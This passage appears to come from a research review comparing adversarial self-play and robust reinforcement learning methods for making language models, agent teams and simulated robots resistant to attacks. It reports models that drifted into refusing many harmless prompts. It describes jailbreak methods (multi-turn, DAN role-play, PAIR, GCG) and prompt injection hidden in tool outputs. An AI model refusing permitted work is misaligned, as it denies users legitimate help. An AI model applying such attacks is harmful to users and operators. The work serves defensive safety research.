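| Qwen, 14 billion | 74.2 → 37.2 | 13.1 → 6.4 | 99.2 → 96.9 | 36.9 → 38.1 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 67.5 → 21.4 | 25.9 → 14.4 | 98.4 → 93.6 | 24.7 → 21.4 |
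| Llama, safety removed | 99.1 → 24.0 | 65.4 → 22.1 | 99.2 → 80.6 | 19.7 → 16.3 |

The Qwen models became much safer with a small drop in compliance. The Llama models' safety improved more on WildJailbreak, but they also lost more usefulness. None of the models became robust in absolute terms. X-Teaming, an attack that spreads a harmful request over several turns of conversation, still succeeded 66% of the time against the largest Qwen model, down from 76%.

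Comparing self-play with training on a fixed set of prompts is a better test of the adaptive attacker. For the largest Qwen model, 37.2% of WildJailbreak attacks succeeded after self-play, compared with 50.5% after training on fixed prompts. On HarmBench, the rates were 6.4% and 8.4%. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and for Llama, self-play did no better than fixed prompts on HarmBench. The advantage of self-play was therefore most consistent on WildJailbreak, which also supplied the training seeds.

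The rewards measure whether the model refused, but not how good its answer was. This gap showed up on AlpacaEval, where self-play alone cut the largest Qwen model's score from 36.9 to 21.0. Liu and colleagues restored the score by mixing in supervised training on harmless conversations, and all the results in the table include this step.

They attribute the drop to optimising the game's reward alone. But training on fixed prompts without the extra step caused a similar drop, to 22.5, so the attacker is unlikely to be responsible. Self-play without the private reasoning kept the score at 37.7, which suggests the reasoning format contributed to the drop.

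With neither the reasoning nor the supervised step, the ordinary Llama model answered only 52.8% of the harmless prompts, though only 2.4% of WildJailbreak attacks succeeded. It drifted a long way towards refusing everything, even though half of its training prompts were harmless and its attacker was rewarded for needless refusals. Payoffs that rule out a bad equilibrium in theory don't guarantee that training will avoid it.

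### Why AdvGame swaps the goals

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, object to the zero-sum payoff. In their method, AdvGame, an attacker also rewrites harmful and harmless seeds, but the attacker and defender are separate models whose payoffs aren't opposites.

The AdvGame defender should comply with harmless requests and deflect harmful ones by engaging with the subject and offering safe, related information instead of flatly refusing. A judge model rates compliance on harmless prompts and deflection on harmful ones. An attacker with the negated payoff would look for whatever lowers those ratings, including gibberish replies, which neither comply nor deflect well.

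AdvGame therefore sets the attacker's payoff to the compliance rating on a harmful seed and the deflection rating on a harmless seed. The table uses invented ratings from 0 to 10.

| Prompt | Reply | Defender | Attacker, negated payoff | Attacker, swapped goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Good deflection | 9 | −9 | 1 |
| Harmful | Harmful instructions | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Harmful | Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
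| Harmless | Helpful answer | 9 | −9 | 0 |
| Harmless | Needless deflection | 1 | −1 | 9 |
| Harmless | Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the attacker's payoff is the negative of the defender's, gibberish from the defender is as good for the attacker as harmful instructions, and slightly better than a needless deflection. If their goals are swapped instead, the attacker gets no reward for gibberish. It has to make the defender confuse the two kinds of request, by answering a harmful one or deflecting a harmless one.

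This attacker is quality-aware but not fully opposed to the defender. On harmful seeds it resembles a quality-preserving adversary, since its payoff rewards a fluent and useful reply to a request the defender should have refused. On harmless seeds it attacks quality directly, but only by making the defender overly cautious. AdvGame and Self-RedTeam therefore differ in how quality enters the attacker's payoff. Comparing them can't show whether quality should enter at all, because neither has a safety-only attacker.

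Paulus and colleagues argue that the negated payoff makes the attacker's job too easy, so training won't approach the equilibrium and the defender won't become robust. The argument is plausible, but it applies better to their own judge than to Self-RedTeam. If WildGuard labels a garbled reply to the Linux question as neither harmful nor a refusal, Self-RedTeam's defender gets its full reward and the attacker gains nothing. If the defender gave the same reply to a harmful prompt, it would lose only the refusal part of its reward.

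The harm from gibberish also depends on who receives it. In a chat, the attacker usually receives the reply, so making the chatbot produce gibberish achieves very little, and rewarding such disruption steers the attacker's training away from more serious failures. In an agent team, the attacker may have planted text in a hotel listing, and the garbled output then reaches an innocent traveller, so disruption may be one of the failures worth finding.

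### How AdvGame compares with Self-RedTeam

AdvGame's defender was much harder to attack than Self-RedTeam's. The table gives Paulus and colleagues' results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, including versions of AdvGame with one part changed. The first three measures are the percentages of attacks that succeeded. DAN is a set of prompts that tell the model to play a character without rules. Arena-Hard rates the model's answers to difficult requests, and higher is better.

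| Model | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 | 55.5 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 | 52.2 |
| AdvGame, main version | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 61.3 |
| AdvGame, attacker not trained to jailbreak | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 | 61.8 |
| AdvGame, replies judged one at a time | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 | 56.3 |
| AdvGame, no moving average | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 | 60.6 |
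| AdvGame, scalar rewards (GRPO) | 14.9 | 22.3 | 31.7 | 51.5 |

The main version of AdvGame kept or improved its scores on most measures of usefulness, though it answered fewer of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts than Self-RedTeam did (94.4% compared with 98.4%). It also did well against attacks that adapt to the model. PAIR, in which a language model revises its prompt after each failure, succeeded in 7.2% of cases against AdvGame and 37.2% against Self-RedTeam. GCG, which adds strings of nonsense characters, succeeded slightly more often against AdvGame (25.3%), which trains only against readable attacks, than against Self-RedTeam (23.4%).

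For Llama, AdvGame lowered HarmBench attack success to 7.4%, compared with 14.9% for Self-RedTeam, but DAN attacks succeeded more often against AdvGame (42.0% versus 32.3%). The usefulness comparison is less reliable for Llama than for Qwen because Paulus and colleagues used Liu and colleagues' own Qwen model but had to retrain the Llama one from the public code. Their retrained model scored 13.1 on AlpacaEval, down from 29.9 for the original Llama model, a far larger drop than Liu and colleagues reported for theirs.

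The payoff is only one of many differences between the methods.

| | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame, main version |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's payoff | Negative of the defender's | Goals swapped |
| Models | One model plays both roles | Two separate models |
| Judge | Classifier labels each reply | Language model compares two replies |
| Text used for training | Written by the current model | Written by a moving average of recent versions |
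| Best reply to a harmful prompt | Refusal | Deflection |
| Hardware | 4 GPUs for about 2 to 4 hours | 16 GPUs for up to 48 hours |

At the upper limit, AdvGame's training budget is roughly 50 to 100 times larger.

The comparison of replies also changes what the model learns from. Let π(w) and π(l) be the probabilities that the model gives to the preferred reply and the rejected one, and let π₀ stand for the original model. AdvGame's training tries to lower

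−log σ( β · [ log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l)) ] )

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. If training doubles the probability of the preferred reply and halves that of the rejected one, this loss falls from 0.69 to 0.63. The judge never has to decide how good a reply is on an absolute scale, which language models do badly. The attacker learns in the same way from pairs of prompts.

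The ablations suggest that these technical choices account for much of the gain. Without the moving average, attacks on HarmBench and WildJailbreak succeeded more often against AdvGame than against Self-RedTeam, even though AdvGame still had swapped goals and separate models. Judging replies one at a time also reduced safety far more than freezing the attacker did.

The frozen attacker is a baseline for measuring the payoff's effect, because it learned the output format but received no reward for successful attacks. Compared with this baseline, training the attacker with swapped goals lowered attack success by only 0.4 points on HarmBench, 8.1 on WildJailbreak and 4.7 on DAN. A negated payoff could still do worse than none, as the gibberish argument implies, but Paulus and colleagues report no run that negates the payoff and keeps everything else fixed.

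Paulus and colleagues describe the version with scalar rewards as the closest to Self-RedTeam, with the payoff and the separate models as the major changes. It resisted disguised attacks better than Self-RedTeam, with a WildJailbreak success rate of 22.3% instead of 41.1%. It was less resistant to plain harmful requests, with a HarmBench success rate of 8.4% instead of 3.8%, and it answered fewer harmless prompts (93.6% instead of 98.4%). On Llama, 1.7% of HarmBench's disguised attacks succeeded against this version, but it answered only 45.6% of the harmless prompts. Swapping the goals evidently doesn't prevent needless refusals by itself.

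The main version had a milder form of this problem on Llama, where the share of harmless prompts answered fell from 98.8% to 69.9%. Paulus and colleagues attribute the drop to an attacker too weak to find the harmless prompts that were hardest to recognise as harmless. If they are right, a quality-aware payoff protects only against the quality losses the adversary can cause during training. The same limit would apply to an agent search whose adversary is good at sending spam but bad at stalling a booking.

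AdvGame's code is public, so it would be simple to test the effect of the payoff alone with three runs that kept everything else the same, including the mix of seeds. The first run would keep the swapped goals, and the second would reverse the defender's preferences. The third would reward the attacker only for harmful compliance, which would provide the safety-only adversary that both methods lack.

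### The cost of sharing weights

Liu and colleagues chose a single model partly to avoid keeping a second set of weights in memory. They also found that self-play produced more varied attacks than training an attacker against a fixed defender. When the defender was fixed, one tactic made up 86.3% of the attacks.

Paulus and colleagues think that the attacker and defender should not share weights in a safety game. An update that teaches the defender to refuse harmful requests can also teach the attacker not to write them, which weakens the attacks for reasons unrelated to the defence. They also argue that a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted correctly is unsafe to deploy. The first concern has some support, since the ordinary Llama model refused to write attacks at all and they had to start its attacker from a version without safety training.

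Sharing weights also makes the equilibrium guarantee harder to apply. The proof assumes that the defender can switch to refusing while the attacker stays the same, but with shared weights neither player can reliably change alone. Liu and colleagues reduce the interference by normalising rewards separately for each role, which they found critical, but this doesn't give the players separate strategies.

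None of AdvGame's ablations uses a single model as both attacker and defender, so the effect of sharing weights is as uncertain as the effect of the payoff. Automated design mostly avoids this issue because the search doesn't change any model's weights.

### Training agents that have a job to do

A tool-using agent's task comes from its user, not the attacker, so its reward can include finishing that task. ARLAS (2025) moves the attacker–defender game into this setting. Its attacker, as Zong and colleagues describe it, hides harmful instructions in the tool outputs that the agent reads. ARLAS uses population-based training, in which a model trains against a collection of opponents instead of only the latest one. This helps the defender remember how to resist older attacks.

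An agent that stops work whenever a tool output contains an instruction is doing the equivalent of refusing every request, which is roughly how MELON failed on AgentDyn. Rewarding the defender for completed tasks discourages this. Whether to reward the attacker when the defender leaves a task incomplete is a separate choice. The two-prompt example suggests that this choice matters less when training regularly includes ordinary tasks without attacks.

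*AdvEvo-MARL* (2025) trains a whole team, which brings it closer to MaMa. It first trains the attackers on known jailbreak strategies with supervised learning, so that their early attacks aren't trivial. Attackers and defenders then learn together by reinforcement learning. It compares each agent's reward with a baseline shared by all agents in the same role, which makes the updates less noisy and encourages those agents to improve together. According to Zong and colleagues, the agents learn to resist attacks while doing their jobs, so the team needs no separate guard.

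A team of trained agents could fail in different ways from MaMa's approval chains. The trained agents don't need to send approval messages, but every one of them has to resist every attack. An approval chain can tolerate a gullible member, although a corrupted approver can stop the work.

*Evo-MARL* (2025), an earlier method, repeatedly mutates and selects attack prompts while all the task agents train against them. It inserts the attack text into each successive agent's response to imitate an attack spreading through the team. Every agent therefore has to handle possibly malicious messages from other agents, much as the honest agents do in MaMa. Unlike Evo-MARL's inserted text, MaMa's corrupted agent can plan and use its position to try to deceive the others.

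Work on both settings continued in 2026. *AdvSim2Real* (2026) trains web agents against adaptive prompt injection in a simulated web, and *SecPO* (2026) applies adversarial training to prompt injection. TriPlay-RL, which Zong and colleagues also describe, adds an evaluator that learns alongside the attacker and the defender. This could help against attacks that exploit a fixed judge, but it would make payoffs harder to compare because the standard of safety would change during training.

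*GPT-Red* (2026) trains one attacker against a varied set of defenders at once. In controlled runs, defenders that faced a trained attacker improved faster and ended up more robust than those that faced frozen attackers, even frozen attackers that could query the defender. This agrees with AdvGame's result for the frozen attacker and makes it fairly safe to conclude that an adaptive attacker helps.

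Preliminary GPT-Red runs with a single defender produced attacks that didn't always work on other models, because the attacker had learned to probe its opponent and tailor its prompts. More than half of the adaptive attacks in Evolution Under Fire worked on all four other harnesses tested, but those harnesses ran on the same model. A design search that reuses old attacks to save money may therefore overrate a new design, especially one that also changes the model. MaMa avoids this error by attacking every new team from scratch, which is expensive.

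## Robust reinforcement learning with one agent and one adversary

Neither Self-RedTeam nor AdvGame included a run in which only the attacker's payoff changed. Experiments that trained simulated robots and cars have come closer to this.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy to control a machine. At each step, the policy observes the machine's state, such as its position and speed, and chooses an action, such as how hard to brake. It then receives a reward, and training aims to increase the expected total reward. The reward usually measures how well the machine does its task, so it corresponds to quality. Safety is often one term in the reward, such as a penalty for leaving the road, although some researchers measure it separately.

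### Pushing a robot off balance

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) wanted policies that still work when the real world differs from the simulator. They treated every such difference as an extra force. Unexpectedly high friction, for example, acts like a push against the direction of motion, so a policy that can withstand whatever pushes an opponent chooses should also cope with friction.

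Their method is a zero-sum Markov game, which runs over many steps and in which the next state depends only on the current state and both players' actions. At each step the robot receives a reward r and the adversary receives −r, so the adversary is fully opposed. If μ is the robot's policy and ν the adversary's, the robot's problem is

maximise over μ: [ minimum over ν of E( sum of r over all steps ) ]

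Training alternates between improving the robot against a fixed adversary and improving the adversary against a fixed robot. If the adversary never changed, the robot could overfit to one pattern of pushes.

The adversary learned some sensible tactics. In a task where a cart balances a pole, it pushed a leaning pole further in the same direction. When the cart was moving fast with the pole upright, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel, because the cart could have recovered from the opposite push by slowing down.

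Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies for each of five simulated tasks, with and without the adversary. When tested without disturbances, the best adversarially trained policy scored higher on two tasks (5,444 against 5,093 for a running robot, and 5,854 against 5,418 for a two-legged walker). It tied on the pole task and scored about 1% lower on the other two. Adversarially trained policies also performed better when the robot's mass or the floor's friction changed.

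So even a fully opposed adversary doesn't have to reduce clean quality compared with having no adversary. But Pinto and colleagues didn't try other payoffs or measure safety separately from reward. They also warned that very strong forces make training unstable, and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always stop the robot from doing its task. Much of the later work tries to solve this problem, often by changing what the adversary is rewarded for.

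### A driving test with two payoffs and two training methods

Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer compared a fully opposed adversary with a regulated one in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. Their simulated car starts in the middle of a straight three-lane road at 10 metres per second and has ten seconds to reach and hold a randomly chosen lane. There are no other vehicles, so a "collision" means leaving the road.

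The driving policy sets the acceleration and steering, and the adversary can disturb each by up to 20% of its maximum. The policy's reward, r₁, depends mostly on the vehicle's distance from the centre of the target lane. It also rises with speed and falls with heavy steering or acceleration. Leaving the road gives −5 and ends the run.

The fully opposed adversary receives −r₁. The regulated adversary receives

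−r₁ + 3 · (number of disturbances below their maximum)

The bonus at each step is therefore 0, 3 or 6, depending on how many of the two disturbances stay below the limit. A disturbance just under the limit earns the full bonus. But the adversary's outputs vary randomly around an average, so it loses the bonus more often as that average approaches the limit.

Ma and colleagues trained the players under each payoff with two methods. In the alternating method of Pinto and colleagues, each player learns to beat the latest version of its opponent. In neural fictitious self-play, each player learns to beat the average of its opponent's past behaviour. They also trained a fifth policy, the baseline, without disturbances.

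They tested each policy in 500 runs and recorded its collision rate and its average reward excluding the collision penalty. Some tests used random disturbances concentrated near the limit or a new adversary trained against the finished policy. Others restricted how quickly the car's steering could turn or varied the distance between its axles.

Only the regulated adversary with fictitious self-play improved safety with little loss of reward. The resulting policy had no collisions against the random disturbances or the new adversary. The baseline also had no collisions against the new adversary at first, but it got worse quickly as that adversary learned. When the car changed, the regulated self-play policy was safer than the baseline and earned slightly less reward.

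Both policies trained against the fully opposed adversary did poorly overall on reward and safety, often worse than the baseline. Ma and colleagues observed three failures in this zero-sum training:

- The driver became too cautious and performed poorly.
- The driver couldn't recover from early failures, so training got stuck at a low level of performance.
- The adversary almost always used the largest disturbance, so the driver overfitted to it and coped badly with others.

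The second failure seems less likely in automated agent design, because a search like MaMa can return to an earlier team in its archive. The third could easily occur, since an adversary with one reliable way to stop the work gains little by searching for another.

With alternating training, the bonus reduced failures against the new adversary, but the policy still did poorly across the full set of tests. The improvement therefore depended on combining the payoff with a particular training method, so it is risky to predict what the same payoff would do in a design search.

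The reward formulas suggest that the bonus, besides encouraging restraint, may have shifted the adversary's aim from causing crashes to making the car drive badly. Good driving earns the driver at most 3.5 per step, so an adversary that collects both bonuses gains at least 2.5 for every step the car stays on the road. Forcing the car off the road earns the adversary 5 once, plus that step's bonuses, but ends all further rewards. Unless the run is nearly over or the adversary heavily discounts future rewards, it does better by letting the car continue. The fully opposed adversary, by contrast, loses reward whenever the car drives well, so it benefits from ending the run.

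The experiment has other limits. It covers one simple task, and Ma and colleagues chose the bonus of 3 after trying several values. They describe training one network for each method, so the 500 runs measure how much a finished policy varies between tests but not how much the results would vary if training were repeated. Even 500 runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of about 0.6%. Most importantly for agent design, neither adversary was safety-only, and the regulated one received a bonus for restraint rather than for keeping the task on course.

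### Impossible tasks and regret

An adversary can also hinder training by setting impossible tasks. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020), an adversary places the agent, the goal and the walls in the mazes where the agent trains. An adversary that minimises the agent's reward tends to wall off the goal, so the agent scores zero whatever it does and learns nothing.

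Their method, PAIRED, adds a second agent, called the antagonist, which attempts the same mazes. The adversary's payoff is the learning agent's regret, or how much better the antagonist did:

regret = reward of the antagonist − reward of the learning agent

If the goal is walled off, the learning agent and the antagonist both get zero reward, so the regret is zero. The adversary earns more by building a maze that the antagonist can solve and the learning agent can't. The table illustrates this with three mazes and invented rewards.

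| Maze | Learning agent | Antagonist | Payoff for minimising reward | Payoff for regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Winding path to the goal | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The minimising adversary chooses the walled-off goal, while the regret-maximising adversary chooses the winding path. Regret also helps to set the difficulty. If the agents earn more for reaching the goal quickly, the antagonist scores highest on easy mazes, so the adversary gains most by building the easiest maze that still defeats the learning agent. Once the agent learns to solve it, the adversary has to build a harder one.

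Dennis and colleagues prove that if outcomes fall clearly into success and failure, and some policy succeeds on every solvable task, then minimising the worst-case regret selects such a policy. Suppose successes earn between 0.8 and 1, and failures earn between 0 and 0.1. A policy that succeeds on every solvable task has a regret of at most 0.2 on those tasks and at most 0.1 on the others. A policy that fails on a solvable task has a regret of at least 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 there, so it cannot minimise the worst-case regret. Maximising the worst-case reward gives no such guarantee, because if one task is impossible, even a policy that fails on every task may have the highest achievable worst-case reward.

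Dennis and colleagues kept PAIRED's design for the agent and the minimising adversary, and only removed the antagonist and changed the payoff accordingly. This makes the comparison unusually well controlled, although PAIRED trains an extra agent. They tested the agents on mazes that were not used in training, with ten attempts for each of five training runs.

| Training | Success in Labyrinth | Success in Maze |
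|---|---|---|
| Random mazes | 0% | 0% |
| Minimising adversary | 10% | 0% |
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |

In a second experiment, the adversary twisted the joints of a one-legged hopping robot. Its maximum strength rose from a tenth of the robot's to equal the robot's over 300 rounds of training. At full strength, the minimising adversary held the robot's reward at zero for the rest of training. PAIRED's adversary kept the task possible, and the robot it trained performed better when mass and friction changed.

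These results concern only quality, since nothing in the mazes is dangerous. They show that a fully opposed adversary can be a poor training partner even when the designer cares only about quality. AdvGame argues against rewarding gibberish for a similar reason, which is that an attacker with an easy way to win stops looking for useful weaknesses.

A design search could calculate regret by running the same attack on several teams and comparing the team under test with the best of the others. This would be simple when the attack is malicious text in a hotel listing, since every team can read the same listing. It would be harder when the attack is a compromised agent, because each team may have different agents with different jobs.

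Regret would be a poor measure of worst-case safety, though. If every team in the comparison lets a corrupted mail agent send spam, the regret is zero, but the traveller's contacts still get the spam. A search could use regret to choose which attacks to show the designer and a safety-only adversary to measure the harm.

### Easing off when the robot is about to fall

Training methods have changed since the driving work (2019) and PAIRED (2020). *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews several later attempts to stabilise training against an adversary. Kaiqing Zhang, Bin Hu and Tamer Başar found in 2020 that the original method could be unstable even for simple linear systems. One later method, CAT (2022), gradually makes the adversary stronger, and another, QARL (2024), gradually makes it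 more rational.

Wu and colleagues' own method, RACER, changes the adversary's payoff to

−( r + R(s) )

where r is the robot's reward and R(s) measures how close state s is to failure. For a walking robot, R(s) rises when its torso drops below a set height or it slows down too much. The adversary therefore loses payoff when the robot is already in danger, and attacks less forcefully there. The reasoning is that a robot learns little from another push when it is already falling.

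RACER's rule weakens attacks in risky states, which is almost the reverse of a safety-only adversary that would seek those states out. Wu and colleagues compared this rule with the opposite rule, which strengthens attacks in risky states, and with a version that ignores risk. On a simulated walker, RACER's rule gave the highest and steadiest rewards, and the opposite rule made training much less stable. This comparison isolates the effect of how risk is treated better than the driving experiment isolates the effect of its bonus, but it covers one task and reports total reward without a separate safety score.

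After training, they also tested the finished policies against new adversaries. The table gives the average reward and standard deviation over five training runs.

| Method | Walker | Hopper | Running robot | Cart and pole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original adversarial method | 258 ± 50 | 153 ± 112 | 268 ± 52 | 498 ± 1 |
| QARL | 254 ± 47 | 145 ± 196 | 293 ± 42 | 498 ± 1 |
| RACER | 300 ± 47 | 190 ± 191 | 310 ± 27 | 499 ± 0 |

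RACER had the highest average on every task, but the hopper results varied so much that its lead there may be due to chance. The original method did about as well as QARL, which is newer and more complicated, on three of the four tasks. RACER also includes a second change, which keeps its two estimates of future reward from drifting apart. Removing either this change or the new payoff hurt performance, so the new payoff explains only part of RACER's improvement.

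In agent design, there is less reason to limit the adversary's strength. A policy network learns from many small adjustments, and repeated falls that it cannot avoid can overwhelm the other training signals. MaMa's designer reads the record of an attack, so even a single run in which the planner empties the traveller's bank account could be very informative.

### Attacks that improve the score

So far, safety has been part of the reward or absent from the results. Safe reinforcement learning keeps the two apart, which makes it a closer match for the trade-off in agent design. Its usual problem is

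maximise V_r(π), subject to V_c(π) ≤ κ

where V_r(π) is the expected total reward of policy π, V_c(π) is its expected total cost from breaking safety rules, and κ is the highest cost allowed. This works like a safety floor in a design search.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, attacked policies trained in this way. (They are a different group from the Liu and colleagues who built Self-RedTeam.) Their attacker can't touch the machine. It can only make small changes to what the policy observes, as a faulty sensor might. They compared two payoffs:

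- The cost-maximising attacker tries to raise V_c, so it is a safety-only adversary.
- The reward-maximising attacker tries to raise V_r. Its payoff doesn't mention harm, and it appears to want the same thing as the robot's owner.

The second attacker is dangerous because the best safe policy already earns the highest reward available within the rules, so any attack that makes it earn more must also make it break them. If the attacked behaviour were still safe, it would itself be a safe policy with a higher reward, and the original would not have been the best. Liu and colleagues call behaviour that earns more than the best safe policy "tempting".

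An agent team could have the same weakness. Suppose a team books trips on a strict budget, and its trips get better ratings when the hotels are nicer. An attacker changes a hotel's listed currency so that an expensive room looks cheap. The team books the room, and the trip gets a better rating but goes over budget.

The argument applies only if breaking the rules can raise the reward and the attacker is powerful enough to make that happen. It also assumes that the policy is already the best safe one, since a mediocre policy could earn more reward without becoming unsafe.

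Liu and colleagues tested cars, drones and four-legged "ants" on two tasks. In the Run task, the robot gets more reward for going faster but has to obey a speed limit. In the Circle task, it gets more reward for following a large circle but has to stay inside a smaller safe area. Each table cell gives the reward and then the cost, for policies with no special defence.

| Task | No attack | Cost-maximising attack | Reward-maximising attack |
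|---|---|---|---|
| Car, Run | 561, 0.2 | 625, 184 | 625, 184 |
| Drone, Run | 346, 0.0 | 340, 79 | 359, 79 |
| Ant, Run | 703, 1.3 | 693, 66 | 714, 121 |
| Car, Circle | 447, 1.3 | 248, 39 | 296, 89 |
| Drone, Circle | 707, 4.6 | 153, 24 | 122, 20 |
| Ant, Circle | 187, 4.5 | 186, 67 | 232, 81 |

On four of the six tasks, the reward-maximising attack raised both the reward and the cost. Someone who monitored only the car's reward in the Run task would have seen an 11% improvement and missed the rise in cost from almost nothing to 184. On the other two tasks, the attack was easy to notice because the reward fell sharply, even though the attacker was trying to raise it.

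An older attack, which tries to lower rewards by pushing the policy's actions as far as possible from normal, was poor at causing violations. On the car's Circle task, it was less effective than random noise. Liu and colleagues suggest that lowering the reward may keep the robot away from dangerous areas, since a car that barely moves won't break the speed limit. This supports the earlier algebraic result that an adversary that focuses on lowering quality can make a system look safer than it is.

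The reward-maximising attack caused clearly more harm than the cost-maximising attack on three tasks, although the cost-maximising attack should by definition cause the most. That definition assumes a perfect search, whereas the actual attackers relied on learned estimates of future cost and reward. A policy that rarely breaks the rules provides few violations for training the cost estimate, which may have weakened the cost-maximising attacker. A safety-only adversary in a design search could have the same problem if almost all its early attacks get the top safety score.

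### Training against each kind of attacker

Liu and colleagues also trained new policies against each attacker, keeping the rest of the method unchanged. They describe this mainly as a defence, but it also compares a safety-only adversary with one whose objective is task reward. The cost in the table is the higher of the average costs under the two attacks, which gives a rough worst case. Each figure is an average over five training runs, with 50 tests per run.

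| Task | No adversary: clean reward | Cost-maximising adversary: clean reward, worst cost | Reward-maximising adversary: clean reward, worst cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, Run | 561 | 506, 0.0 | 498, 0.0 |
| Drone, Run | 346 | 263, 13.5 | 226, 6.6 |
| Ant, Run | 703 | 615, 5.3 | 596, 1.6 |
| Car, Circle | 447 | 270, 9.0 | 275, 2.2 |
| Drone, Circle | 707 | 310, 11.2 | 358, 6.8 |
| Ant, Circle | 187 | 122, 9.0 | 123, 5.7 |

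Training against either attacker made the policies much safer but reduced their clean reward by about 10% for the car on the Run task and by half or more for the drone on the Circle task. Nöther and colleagues reported far smaller changes in clean quality for MaMa with one compromised agent.

The choice of payoff also seems to have mattered. Policies trained against the reward-maximising attacker had a lower worst cost on five tasks, and both costs were almost zero on the sixth. They gave up some clean reward on the Run tasks, which looks like a move along the frontier between reward and cost. On the Circle tasks they did at least as well on both measures, which looks more like a better frontier. But many of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The drone's worst cost of 13.5, for example, has a standard deviation of 13.8.

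Most policies were better at resisting the attacker they had trained against. All six policies trained against the cost-maximising attacker had higher costs under the other attack. In theory, a policy that stays within the limit under the most harmful attack is safe under any attack of the same size, but the attacker in training evidently wasn't finding the most harmful attack. This is a good reason to test a finished agent team against adversaries with different payoffs, even if the design search used only one.

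Some of the other defences in the study also failed by giving up too much reward for safety. One drone policy never broke a rule under any of the reported attacks, but its reward was 0.3, compared with 346 for the undefended drone. When Liu and colleagues identify the safest policies, they exclude any that earn less than 30% of the undefended reward. Their theory also allows for this kind of failure. Its limit on the harm from an attack shrinks as the policy reacts less to its observations, so a policy that ignores them can't be attacked through them, even though it would be useless for almost any task.

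### One adversary for safety and another for performance

A designer can train an agent against two adversaries instead of choosing one payoff for a single adversary. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called DRAC, in which a safety adversary tries to make the agent violate its safety constraints and a performance adversary tries to reduce its reward.

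DRAC first has to work out which states are safe. A function h(x) is zero or more when state x is within the limits. For a cart that must keep its pole within 0.2 radians of vertical, h could be 0.2 minus the size of the tilt. A pole tilted by 0.19 radians is still within the limit, but if it is falling fast, nothing can save it. DRAC therefore estimates a safety value that looks ahead:

Q_h(x, u, a) = min{ h(x), max over u′ [ min over a′ of Q_h(x′, u′, a′) ] }

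Here u is the machine's action, a is the disturbance, and x′ is the state that follows. The value is negative if the state is already outside the limits, or if a disturbance can eventually push it outside them, no matter what the machine does. Li and colleagues use the term "robust invariant set" for the set of states from which the machine can always stay safe.

DRAC then trains a safety policy to maximize the safety value against the safety adversary. It also trains a task policy to maximize reward against the performance adversary, using only actions that keep the machine in the robust invariant set. If the machine has already left that set, the task policy's objective is safety instead of reward.

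Li and colleagues tested the cart, a racing car and a two-legged walker without disturbances, against the safety adversary, and against the performance adversary. They also removed DRAC's performance adversary to find out what it contributed. The results, which they give as learning curves from five training runs, suggest a clear division of labour:

| Method | Adversary in training | Result |
|---|---|---|
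| Adversarial training with a bonus for staying safe | One, fully opposed | Heavy violations, even without an attack |
| Two standard safe-learning methods | None | Safe without an attack, unsafe under attack |
| DRAC without its performance adversary | Safety only | Safe in all three tests |
| Full DRAC | Safety and performance | Safe in all three tests, with considerably higher reward |

Training against the safety adversary alone kept the machine safe, even under performance attacks it had not met in training. Adding the performance adversary raised the reward without making the machine less safe. Full DRAC also earned more reward than the two standard safe-learning methods when there was no attack. Of the experiments with one agent and one machine, this one gives the strongest support for making training quality-aware, as long as the safety-only adversary is kept.

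However, the test attackers favoured full DRAC because they came from its own training. Full DRAC had trained against that performance adversary, while the version with only a safety adversary had not. Training a new attacker against each finished policy, as in the driving experiment, would have been fairer. The comparison also adds an adversary instead of changing one adversary's payoff, so it can't show how a single adversary with a combined payoff would perform.

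The bonus for staying safe failed because enough task reward could make up for losing it, and a weighted sum has the same weakness in agent design. DRAC gives safety priority instead. A version of MaMa could do the same by using its safety-only adversary to check whether each team meets a safety floor, then using a quality-minimising adversary to help rank the teams that do. Attacking every team twice would double the number of attacked runs, but the program could skip the second attack on teams that fail the first.

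DRAC's guarantee would not carry over to language model agents, because its proof assumes a finite number of states and a next state fully determined by the current state and the two players' actions. Language models respond unpredictably, and a conversation between agents has no measurement, like a pole's angle, that shows how close the team is to doing harm. A judge model could score each message for danger, but the floor would then depend on how reliable the judge is.

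## Robust multi-agent reinforcement learning with compromised teammates

The robots and cars in the single-agent experiments faced attacks from outside, such as a push or a false sensor reading. A compromised agent attacks from inside a team whose other members rely on its work and don't know it is compromised. Researchers in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several agents learn together from one shared reward, have worked on this threat since at least 2019. Some use the term Byzantine failure, meaning that a member may do anything and the others can't tell in advance which member it is.

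This setting is fairly close to MaMa's. In both, an adversary takes over a limited number of agents for a whole run, and the honest agents see only part of what is happening. The defences differ more, because MaMa's designer can add an approver or remove a tool, whereas these methods keep every agent's role and abilities the same and train the agents to behave differently.

### An adversary that opposes the whole reward

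When a team has a single reward, the obvious payoff for an adversary is the negative of that reward. *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (Liu, Chakraborty et al., 2023) treats an attack by one agent on another as a zero-sum game even if the two started out as partners. Adversaries in this literature are therefore usually fully opposed to the team, though few researchers present that as a choice.

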